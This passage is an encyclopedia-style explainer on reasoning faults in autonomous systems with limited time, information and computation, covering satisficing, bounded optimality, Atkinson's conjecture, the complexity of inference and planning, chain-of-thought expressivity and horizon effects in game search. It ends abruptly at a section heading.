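# Reasoning faults in autonomous systems with limited time, information and computation

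## What is a reasoning fault, and what does limited computation have to do with it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides what to do with little or no human involvement, in situations its designers could not list in advance. Examples include planetary rovers, driverless cars and software agents built on language models. These systems rarely have the time, data or computing power to examine everything relevant to their conclusions. A reasoning fault is a defect in how a system draws conclusions from the information it has. Such a defect can be hard to distinguish from bad luck, because even a system that reasons correctly from incomplete information will sometimes be wrong.

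Route planning gives an everyday example. One Sunday in June 2019, a crash held up traffic on Peña Boulevard, the road to Denver International Airport, and Google Maps offered drivers a detour. One driver, Connie Monsees, saw estimates of 43 minutes by the main road and 23 by the detour, according to CBS News' *Google Maps Mishap* (2019). She took the detour, which followed a dirt road that rain had turned to mud. Some cars could not get through, and about 100 others got stuck behind them. In dry weather the road is hard-packed dirt, according to The Drive's *100 Cars Stuck on Muddy Colorado Road*.

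The recommendation relied on a correct comparison, since 23 is less than 43. Google said that road size and directness were among the many factors behind a route, and attributed the trouble to "unforeseen circumstances such as weather". If that explanation is complete, the calculation was sound but left out a fact that made its conclusion wrong. Monsees made much the same inference when she saw other cars turning down the dirt road and took that as a sign that it was fine. A route planner is a borderline case of an autonomous system, since a person still steers, but the same kind of fault can occur in a robot that drives itself.

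### Faults, symptoms and causes

An inference is any step from information a system holds to a conclusion it did not hold before. For example, a system might infer a speed from two distance readings or a route from a map. When inference goes wrong, an observer sees a symptom, such as a wrong answer, a loop, a stall or misplaced confidence. The root cause is the condition whose removal would have prevented the fault, and it may be far from where the symptom appears.

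Dependability engineering, the study of when a computer system deserves trust, has an older vocabulary for this, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2004. Laprie describes it as a chain in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. An activated fault produces an error inside the system, the error propagates until the system fails, and that failure can cause a new fault in whatever depends on the system. Symptoms belong at the failure end of the chain and root causes at the fault end.

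A delivery robot could drive off a kerb for any of the following four reasons, but only the last is a reasoning fault. A cracked lens may have blurred the kerb, which is a hardware fault. A programmer may have entered feet where the code expected metres, which is an ordinary bug. The designers may have scored the robot on speed alone, so that dropping off the kerb was the best way to do what they had asked, which means the robot pursued a bad goal competently. Or the lens, code and goal may all have been in order, but the robot had learned from forty sunny trips that a dark band on the ground is a shadow, and so it mistook the kerb for one.

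The boundary between reasoning faults and ordinary bugs is the least clear. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count a service failure when a system does not comply with its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A units mix-up violates the specification, but the robot that mistook a drop for a shadow may have complied with its specification fully, and checking the code against the design would not have revealed the problem.

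A correct answer doesn't rule out a fault, either. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts the outputs of language models into six categories, and one of them, "hollow convergence", covers correct answers whose reasoning is incomplete, skipped or impossible to verify. Another, "premise hijacking", covers a model that accepts a false assumption and then reasons correctly from it to a wrong answer. So the quality of the answer and the quality of the steps can come apart in both directions. (Another language model did the sorting, which makes the labels only as good as that model's reading of the steps.)

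Some researchers define a reasoning fault by the output instead. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. This is practical because language models are still largely black boxes, so researchers mostly judge their reasoning by their outputs. But it defines faults by their symptoms, so a model that drew the best available conclusion from an outdated document would have failed at reasoning, even though the error came from the document.

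### Three limits, and Simon's answer to them

Time is the most obvious limit. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that it is little use to spend ten minutes working out what would have been best ten minutes ago. Computation is a separate limit that covers speed, memory and numerical accuracy, since computers do not represent real numbers exactly. Information is limited to what the sensors picked up and what the database holds.

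Lacking information is different from lacking computation. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. This person has all the necessary information, because the definition of π fixes the digit, but hasn't done the computation. Doing it would be wasteful if it cost more than the prize. The mud outside Denver is the opposite case, because the planner lacked information. Even a year of computation over a dry-weather map would not have revealed the mud.

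Herbert Simon made these limits part of the theory of rational choice in the 1950s. Economists at the time worked with "economic man", an imaginary chooser who has complete information about his options, foresees their consequences and can calculate which is best. Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have, and he called this bounded rationality. Chess was one of his examples. The textbook procedure, minimax, assumes the best reply from each side at every turn and works backwards from the end of the game. To apply it in full, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier to solve exactly.

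Herbert Simon proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimising. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, goes through the options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates this with a search for an apartment. An optimiser would list every available apartment, score each on cost, size and distance from work, estimate the chance of getting each one, and choose the one with the highest weighted score. A satisficer decides what would be good enough and takes the first apartment that qualifies. Satisficing needs one comparison per apartment and almost no memory.

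Whether satisficing is a standard of rationality or a concession to weakness is disputed. On a common reading, which the encyclopedia follows, Simon meant it as the standard itself, so a person who does not optimise is not thereby defective. In his early work, however, he wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". A more serious problem is where to set the threshold for what counts as good enough. A buyer who sets it too low will take the first car on the lot, and working out the right level may take as much computation as optimising would have. Diagnosing faults also requires a general account of how a bounded system ought to be designed. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper on what AI should aim for, say that Simon's work on satisficing produced no such account, though they credit it with describing how various real choosers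 behave.

### When a wrong answer is not a fault

Perfect rationality, in the classical sense that Russell and Subramanian describe, means choosing the option with the highest expected value given one's information. A perfect reasoner can still lose bets because it may not know everything relevant.

Suppose that a driver who gets stuck on the Denver detour takes three hours to arrive, which is a made-up figure. The detour then takes 23 minutes with probability *p* and 180 minutes with probability 1 − *p*, so it is faster on average than the 43-minute road when *p* is above about 0.87. Nearly every car gets through on dry, hard-packed dirt, so the detour is the right choice in those conditions, even though an occasional driver breaks an axle. After heavy rain, *p* may be far lower. A planner that took the detour then would be at fault if it had ignored a rain report in its data, but if it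 had no access to such a report, the detour was a reasonable gamble even if the car got stuck.

Limits on computation call for the same allowance. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak observed that checking even 140 independent beliefs for consistency is infeasible. There are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², ways to mark the beliefs true or false, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) If "ought" implies "can", nobody is obliged to run that check, and an undetected inconsistency among the beliefs is not a sign of a defect.

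The allowance for limited computation can be too generous. Cherniak's minimal condition was that a rational agent would sometimes eliminate some of its inconsistencies. A reasoner that corrected a few inconsistent beliefs one day a week and none on other days would meet this condition, even though something is plainly wrong with it.

Russell and Subramanian supply a stricter standard, which they call bounded optimality: behaving as well as possible given one's computational resources. Fix a machine *M* and let *L* be the set of all programs that *M* can run. Put the machine in an environment *E*, and write *V(l, M, E)* for the value that program *l* achieves there. The bounded-optimal program is

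*l\** = argmax *V(l, M, E)*, taken over every *l* in *L*.

Every candidate program runs on the same machine and is timed by the same clock, so slow deliberation automatically counts against it. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that would certainly find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. That program could count as rational under older definitions, but not under this one, because it runs out of time. The definition also ranks programs rather than single decisions, so one lucky or unlucky outcome does not determine whether a program is good.

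Nobody can compute *l\** for a car or a household robot, and if every shortfall from it counted as a reasoning fault, every real system would be faulty. The usable definition is comparative, so anyone who alleges a reasoning fault has to name a rule that the same machine could have run on the same data before the same deadline, and show that this rule does better across the situations the system is meant to handle. Doing better in the one case that went wrong isn't enough, since someone with hindsight can always find such a rule.

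By this standard, it is unclear whether the Denver case was a reasoning fault. Ranking unpaved roads lower after rain seems to take little computation, and weather reports are easy to get. But the rule would also steer drivers away from many passable dirt roads, and the news accounts don't show whether it would help overall. The map may also have been wrong, which would be an error in the data regardless of how the planner used it. City officials said that the road was private property, according to the Miami Herald's *Google Maps detour strands dozens of airport-bound Denver drivers* (2019), while Google disputed that it was marked as private.

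Some philosophers reject fitting the standard to the reasoner. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee hold that people are bound by certain standards of justified belief even when meeting them is beyond normal human limits. For example, a mother may be unable to face the evidence that her son committed a crime, but the belief that fits her evidence is still that he did. They may well be right about justification, but an engineer looking for something to repair needs to know whether the reasoner has a defect, which is a separate question from whether the evidence supports a conclusion. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, takes the engineer's view of today's software agents and counts a decision as correct if it was sensible given the agent's knowledge and abilities at the time.

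### Atkinson's conjecture

Simon, Russell and Subramanian treated limited resources mainly as a fact that a good design has to respect. David Atkinson, a researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition who had earlier worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treated them as a source of breakdowns. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, he had already argued that testing and formal methods cannot give strong guarantees for machines with a near-infinite number of possible states. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, went on to ask what might go wrong in such machines that does not go wrong in other automation, and whether an attacker could bring it about. He set the familiar run of software and system faults aside. His argument starts from computational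 complexity, the measure of how much time and memory an algorithm needs:

1. Deciding what to do next amounts, in the abstract, to maximising a utility function, which is a score for how good each outcome would be.
2. Algorithms that do this are typically very expensive, and may need time or memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
3. Outside trivial domains, then, no system can do it strictly. The possible courses of action are potentially infinite, no machine can obtain and store every relevant fact, and the results of an action are uncertain when other actors are about.
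4. An autonomous system therefore always decides under limits of information, computation and time, and the most it can do is satisfice.

The philosopher John Pollock pointed out that a week can easily contain 300 decisions. With only two options for each, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible plans for the week, or roughly 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

Atkinson therefore conjectured that "a principal source" of the new kinds of fault in autonomous systems is having to ration scarce computing power when time and information are also short. He looked for such faults in goals, planning, belief, learning and inference. He described three faults of inference. In *invalid logic*, a system reaches a false answer from true data because it has too little experience, and it is overconfident in that answer. In the *fallacy fallacy*, a system dismisses a conclusion,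 which may be true, because it could not construct an argument for it. In *solipsism*, a system gives its own inferences more weight than its sensor data.

The conjecture does not follow from the four steps, though the steps themselves are hard to dispute. Every autonomous system has limited resources, including those that work well, so the limits alone cannot explain why a particular system fails. "Principal" is also a comparative claim, and supporting it would require collecting faults and counting how many result from scarce computation and how many from poor training data, bad modelling or something else. Atkinson reported no experiments or counts. He offered examples, some of them by his own account familiar from long sessions with intelligent systems and others speculative. Yet two paragraphs after the conjecture, he made the much stronger claim that the fault modes arise "directly"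 from the limits that complexity imposes.

His inference faults also fit the conjecture unevenly. He names a bounded search, which is a limit on computation, as one possible cause of the fallacy fallacy. He attributes invalid logic to insufficient experience, so a faster processor would not obviously help. Solipsism concerns how much weight a system gives to each kind of evidence, and a system could get that wrong even with ample computing power. The conjecture also mentions limited information, which covers invalid logic but makes the claim much easier to satisfy.

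Atkinson uses the word "psychopathology" in his title as an analogy. He says the paper grew out of a bit of fun with fictional robots run amok, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he admits that the comparison with human mental illness is imperfect. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), a later taxonomy, uses the same comparison to name 32 dysfunctions and also cautions against taking it literally. Such names can help people recognise a pattern, but they do little to diagnose its cause. One of the 32, "obsessive-computational disorder", means getting trapped in unnecessary, repetitive reasoning loops, a symptom that could have many causes.

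### How a language-model agent works

Much of the recent evidence about reasoning faults comes from systems built on language models, which barely existed when Atkinson wrote. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model carries out a long calculation by writing down the steps. The thinking budget caps the number of tokens it may use for this. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, and it must hold the instructions, the chain of thought and any documents. Engineers turn the model into an agent by placing it in a loop with tools such as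 a search engine, a calculator or a program that edits files. The model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues until it gives a final answer or the budget runs out.

This design has all the limits Simon described. The thinking budget limits computation and, since tokens take time to produce, time as well. The context window limits memory, and the available tools limit what information the agent can obtain. Foster adds that older planning programs searched within a model of the world that engineers had written beforehand, whereas a language-model agent also has to determine, while it is acting, which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether an action can be reversed. The agent therefore uses some of its limited computation to work out what the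 problem is.

These agents also allow a more direct test of the conjecture than anything in Atkinson's paper. An operator can raise the thinking budget while keeping the model, question and tools the same. If a wrong answer then reliably disappears, scarce computation was a root cause. If it persists after a large increase, the operator has to look for another cause. Operators of chess programs have long been able to run a similar test by letting the program search deeper. The result is harder to interpret with a language model, because a longer chain of thought also uses more of the context window, which is itself limited.

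## Could a better algorithm avoid these faults altogether?

If a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is true, no algorithm can be both fast and right on every problem of inference or planning. The difficulty begins with the number of possible situations. Suppose that the delivery robot describes its surroundings with 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether the dark band ahead is a drop, whether the sun is out and whether a wheel is slipping. The most direct way to reason about them is to use a table that gives the probability of every combination. That table needs 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion. Each additional variable doubles its size, so a computer with a thousand times the memory would have room for only about ten more variables.

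A Bayesian network can often hold the same information in far less space. It links each variable to the few others that directly influence it, called its parents, and stores the variable's probabilities for each combination of their values. Multiplying these gives any entry of the full table:

Pr[*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ] = ∏ Pr[*X*ᵢ | parents of *X*ᵢ]

If no variable has more than three parents, 30 variables need at most 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers. But the robot still has to use those numbers to calculate how probable a drop is, given what its camera shows. The simplest method adds up the probabilities of every combination of values that fits the observation. With one variable observed, there are 2²⁹ such combinations, or more than 500 million. Faster methods avoid most of this work on some networks, but Cooper's theorem, described below, gives strong reason to think that no method does so on all of them.

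### What "NP-hard" means

Computer scientists call an algorithm polynomial, or loosely "fast", if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class for which they can at least check a proposed solution. A standard example is 3SAT, which University of Illinois course notes illustrate with this formula:

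(X or Y or Z) and (X or not Y or not Z) and (X or W or Y)

The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. This formula is easy because setting X to true is enough. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments. Checking one assignment is quick, but nobody has shown that any method is fast on all such formulas. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

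### Why estimating probabilities is hard

*The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode a logical formula. In a network for the formula above, W, X, Y and Z are independent coin flips. Each bracket has a variable that is true exactly when at least one of its terms is true, and a final variable is true exactly when all three brackets are. Of the 16 possible assignments, 11 satisfy the formula, so the final variable has a probability of 11/16 of being true. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when a solution exists. A program that could quickly compute it for every network could therefore quickly solve every 3SAT problem.

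Cooper's theorem assumes that the algorithm must handle any network and any set of observations. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some classes of network are easier. For example, exact inference is fast if at most one path connects any two variables.

Dagum and Luby (1993) showed in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that guaranteeing the accuracy of an approximate answer is also NP-hard. This applies both to absolute error, where the estimate must lie within ε of the true probability *p*, and to relative error, where it must lie between *p*/(1 + ε) and *p*(1 + ε). For absolute error, it is true of any bound below 0.5, according to the textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*. A bound just below 0.5 is a very weak guarantee, since a program that answers 0.5 to every question is never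 off by more than 0.5.

Suppose that a fast program always estimated probabilities with an absolute error below 0.5, and that we used it to find the probability that X is true, given that the whole formula is true.

1. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above 0, so at least one solution has X true. Fix X as true.
2. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability is below 1, so at least one solution has X false. Fix X as false.
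3. Do the same for each remaining variable, then check the finished assignment. It satisfies the formula if any assignment does.

The program would thus have solved 3SAT with one question per variable.

Random sampling does not solve the problem in general. Huggins reports that no fast randomised algorithm can achieve either kind of accuracy with high probability, unless another widely believed conjecture is false. Even choosing the number of samples is difficult, because rare events need more of them. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) points out that it is NP-hard to determine whether the required number is finite.

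The encoding of 3SAT depends on certainty, since each bracket is definitely true or false once its terms are known. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extreme probabilities. Roughly, it requires that no event be vastly more probable under one setting of its parents than under another. A hypothetical kerb detector that fires 90% of the time at a kerb and 1% of the time elsewhere has a ratio of 90, which is acceptable. A strict logical rule has probabilities of 1 and 0, so its ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy". This is a difficulty for robot designers, who have good reason to build in strict rules, such as the rule that a robot cannot be in two places at once.

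### Why planning is harder still

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a deliberately simple model of planning. A state is a list of facts that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it works, and postconditions, which it brings about. For instance, moving block C from block A to the table requires C to be on A with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, C is on the table and A is clear. Modelling three blocks this way requires 12 facts and 18 actions.

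Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. A planner can use little memory by trying every possible halfway state, looking for a plan for each half, and splitting those halves the same way. It then has to remember only about log *N* states for a plan of *N* steps. But *n* facts allow 2ⁿ states, and the planner may have to try a great many of them.

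The theorem still holds when each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions, the planner knows the starting state completely, and every action works as intended. Because the planner isn't missing any information, Atkinson is right that computation alone can be an obstacle in this model.

His conclusion that such a system can at least satisfice is less secure, because any plan, however long, already counts as a solution to Bylander's problem. Lowering the standard helps in some domains. A planner can quickly work out how to rearrange blocks by putting them all on the table and then building the stacks, whereas finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard. But Bylander found that only severe restrictions guarantee fast planning. Even when each action has one precondition and one postcondition, he could show only that the problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. Its exact difficulty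 was still open when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*.

### What a language model can compute, with and without a chain of thought

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of consecutive steps in one pass does not grow with the length of the text. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of five cups, and the text gives a long list of swaps between cups. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately must work out where the ball ends up in the same number of layers, however long the list is.

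William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had earlier shown that one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that fire when enough of their inputs do. Under a standard conjecture, the cup problem lies outside this class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how much the model gains by writing intermediate tokens before it answers. Here *n* is the length of the input:

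| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need memory of about log *n* |
| About *n* | Every problem of tracking a fixed number of states, including the cups, but nothing that needs memory much beyond *n* |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

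For the cups, the model writes down the ball's position after each swap. Each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap, so one pass can compute it. The general result for *t* intermediate tokens is

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*),

where CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. On the left are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in *t* steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token for each step. The token records what the machine changed, and the transformer's attention mechanism looks up the latest change at the current position. The right-hand side holds because an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer by storing the tokens written so far and a small amount of working memory.

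The last row of the table connects this theory to the earlier theorems, because a transformer with a polynomial-length chain of thought can solve exactly the problems that a fast conventional algorithm can. If P ≠ NP, a language model cannot quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem by thinking in text, any more than a conventional planner can. Merrill and Sabharwal add that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

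The constructions that show what transformers can do rely on some idealisations, such as attention that weights a set of tokens equally and ignores all others. Theorists have also varied the assumptions about numerical precision, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists several of the resulting bounds. The benefit of intermediate steps does not depend on one assumption about precision, since *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also finds a benefit when precision is fixed.

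The theory's upper limits apply to every trained model of the kind analysed, because no setting of the weights can exceed them. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) says that researchers understand little about how transformers acquire reasoning abilities, and that the evidence is mixed on whether they can reason over longer sequences than they saw in training. The limits concern inputs that grow without end while the network stays the same size. They do not predict whether a particular model will lose track of the ball after 20 swaps or 20,000, or whether a longer chain of thought will help it in practice.

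### From hard problems to actual faults

Everything above about NP-hardness depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Recent claims by AI companies have not changed this. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. It adds that the result would not imply P ≠ NP and that no full review by human mathematicians is on record. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* reports a claim in the other direction, that an AI system has found an unexpectedly quick method for 3SAT. Twyman is not an expert and relays a chatbot's explanation, so the claim needs caution. Even on that account, the running time would grow enormously with the size of the formula, and P versus NP would remain open.

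If P ≠ NP, any fast program that must answer every instance of an NP-hard problem will get infinitely many of them wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, its programmers could correct them all with a stored list of answers, and the program would then be both fast and always right, which P ≠ NP rules out. This is the sound part of Atkinson's argument. It means that no better algorithm for such a problem can be fast, answer every instance and always be right.

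But a system need not always answer. It can also run late or report that it found nothing in time, and neither is a false conclusion. A planner that reaches its time limit may be unable to determine whether a plan exists. If it then reports "no plan exists", it commits Atkinson's fallacy fallacy, dismissing a conclusion for lack of an argument. Reporting "no plan found" would take no extra computation, so the hardness of planning does not excuse the mistake.

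The theorems also don't establish how often hard inputs occur. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its instances are easy. Modern 3SAT solvers solve many practical formulas with thousands of variables, although trying every assignment would be infeasible. Bylander remarked that NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, seem to be hard only within narrow ranges. He also reported that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they are distributed. Whether a robot's problems satisfy those assumptions depends on its surroundings and can't be determined from the theorem. The worst case matters more when an attacker chooses the inputs, which was Atkinson's main concern, because the attacker has a reason to look for hard ones.

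A system can also choose well without doing the hard calculation. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, points out that a choice is rational in the economic sense if it is the best one, whether or not anybody computed that. His example is a traveller who copies a more knowledgeable companion. Connie Monsees followed the same rule outside Denver, but it didn't work because the drivers ahead of her knew no more than she did.

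Complexity theory is least useful for explaining a single failure. Hardness is a property of an infinite family of problems, and any one of them can be solved quickly by a program that prints the right answer. An investigator therefore cannot cite Cooper or Bylander to explain why a particular robot went wrong. For example, Atkinson says that guaranteed detection of conflicting goals during planning is intractable, so planners rely on rules of thumb. Yet he lists three ways a planner could miss a conflict between a goal and a standing policy, such as keeping a crew safe. The planner's model may leave out an interaction, the chain of inferences that would expose the conflict may be too long, or the planner may lack priorities or conditions that determine when it can relax a constraint. More computation would directly address only the overlong chain.

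## What goes wrong when a search stops too early?

A planner that stops partway through a long chain of inferences has to act on an unfinished calculation. Chess programs do this on nearly every move because they can't search to the end of the game. Much of what researchers know about the resulting faults comes from games.

Such a program searches to a limited depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one side). The deepest ply it reaches is its search horizon. There it applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is, for example by adding up the value of the pieces. It then works backwards as minimax does, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. Because the program uses these estimates in place of real outcomes, an event that the evaluation function can't detect at the horizon doesn't affect its choice. Berliner (1973),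 in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting errors the horizon effect.

### A rook that is lost anyway

Suppose the opponent is about to take the program's rook, worth 5 points, and the rook can't escape. The program also has a pawn, worth 1 point, that can advance and give check. The opponent's only legal reply is to capture the pawn with the king. The program searches three plies.

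| First move | Ply 2 | Ply 3 | Score at the horizon | Ply 4 | Real result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary move | Opponent takes the rook | Any move | −5 | Nothing left to take | −5 |
| Pawn check | Opponent takes the pawn | Any move | −1 | Opponent takes the rook | −6 |

The program compares −5 with −1 and gives up the pawn. The opponent then takes the rook as well, which leaves the program a point worse off than if it had accepted the loss of the rook at once.

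A four-ply search would avoid this mistake. But if a second pawn check were available, a program searching four plies would score that line at −2 and make the same kind of mistake, ending at −7. Each extra check delays the loss by two plies. If a program considers ten moves at every turn and skips none, searching two plies deeper means examining a hundred times as many positions.

In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) reported programs that gave up material in this way for five or six moves in a row and went from well ahead to hopelessly behind. He also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain now because a larger one lies beyond its search depth. In one example, White has a pawn about to become a queen. A three-ply search finds that advancing the pawn at once either produces the queen or wins a knight, so the program advances it. Black gives up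 the knight, and White must win with only a bishop and knight, which is hard. Making two bishop moves first would have secured the queen without giving Black that option.

### Searching until the position is quiet

The usual remedy is quiescence search, in which the program checks whether a position at the horizon is quiet enough to score. If captures are available, it follows them until they run out. The side to move can also decline to capture, so the program keeps the original score unless a capture improves it for that side. In the rook example, the opponent is to move at the horizon and can take the rook, so the score of the pawn line falls from −1 to −6 and the program chooses the ordinary move instead.

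This works because the threat was a capture. In another of Berliner's positions, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. A three-ply program gives up a pawn to gain time and then retreats the bishop. At the horizon, Black still needs a quiet pawn advance to trap the bishop and has no capture that wins it, so the program scores the bishop as saved. On its next turn it finds the threat still there, and Berliner expected it to give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again.

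Programmers have added further patches. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program extended the best line by two plies to see whether its advantage lasted. This catches a threat that takes one move to carry out but can miss one that takes two. The Chess Programming Wiki also lists check extensions, which search further when a line contains a check. Extending the search for every kind of move would remove the stopping point, so each patch has to leave out some moves.

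Berliner proposed using the same rules before and after the horizon, or recording every threat the main search finds and testing for it again at the end. His own program, CAPS-II, used the first approach. It examined far fewer moves at each turn than the best programs of the day, so it regularly searched ten plies deep while they searched five. It solved some deep tactical problems but played poorly overall.

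He also thought that ordinary depth-limited search was near its limits, because programs had barely improved between 1968 and 1973. He was too pessimistic. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes faster hardware, which allowed deeper minimax searches, as a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deeper searches still had a horizon, but many of the threats beyond it were too remote for opponents to exploit.

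### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In some games a deeper search is less likely to find the right move, even though it examines everything the shallower search did. Dana Nau and Don Beal discovered this independently around 1980, and it became known as minimax pathology.

Minimax can amplify the evaluation function's errors. Suppose a player has five moves, all of which lose, and the evaluation function wrongly scores a lost position as won 10% of the time. Minimax takes the highest of the five scores, so a single error makes the player's position look won. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single evaluation. If the five positions were so alike that the evaluation function was wrong about all of them or none, the chance would stay at 10%. Looking one ply deeper helps only if the deeper estimates are accurate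 enough to make up for this amplification.

Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, for an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes a program's choice of move worse because it amplifies errors in the evaluation function. The proof assumes that every position has the same number of moves, that errors at different positions are independent, that the evaluation function is no more accurate near the end of the game than at the start, and that the search doesn't reach the end. Under these conditions, as depth increases, all the available moves become increasingly likely to receive the same score, in which case the program has to choose among them at random.

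Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, tested two simple games that differ only in how the board is marked. Two players take turns cutting up a board of squares marked 1 or −1, each time keeping one piece, until a single square is left and its mark decides the winner. The marks are random in the first version, while in the second they depend on values added up along the path of cuts, so neighbouring pieces tend to be similarly good or bad. The evaluation function counts the favourable squares in a piece. Nau measured how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one, which a coin flip would do half the time. The table gives his results for games of seven moves with five choices each, from 3,200 simulated games per version.

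| Search depth | Correct, random marks | Correct, related marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Both versions had the same rules, evaluation function and search, so the difference in results came from how neighbouring positions were related. Most real games resemble the second version. A chess move changes little on the board, so a player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead after any reasonable move. Nau recounts that Judea Pearl identified early endings as another protection. Pearl calculated that, in one class of games, the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with every extra ply to avoid pathology. When he let some lines of play end early, at random depths, the pathology disappeared. Early endings such as checkmates give the search some results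 that are certain.

Zuckerman and colleagues report that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper almost always played better. Exceptions are more common than researchers first thought. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where looking further ahead led to worse decisions in two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle. The risk was greatest where there were many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions had little in common, and the evaluation function could return only a few distinct values. *Thinking Too Much* examines the same question in route-finding, a task much closer to a robot's than chess is. It uses maps from commercial computer games, where a deeper lookahead that doesn't improve the route wastes scarce time.

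Minimax itself is part of the problem, because it treats noisy estimates as exact values. Nau tried a rule that treats each score as the probability of a win. If two moves each have a 60% chance of winning and those chances are independent, his rule scores the position at 1 − 0.4², or 84%, whereas minimax scores it at 60%. His rule avoided the pathology in the random-mark games and chose the right move significantly more often, but in a tournament of 3,200 games it won only slightly more often than minimax did.

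### Short traps in a sampled search

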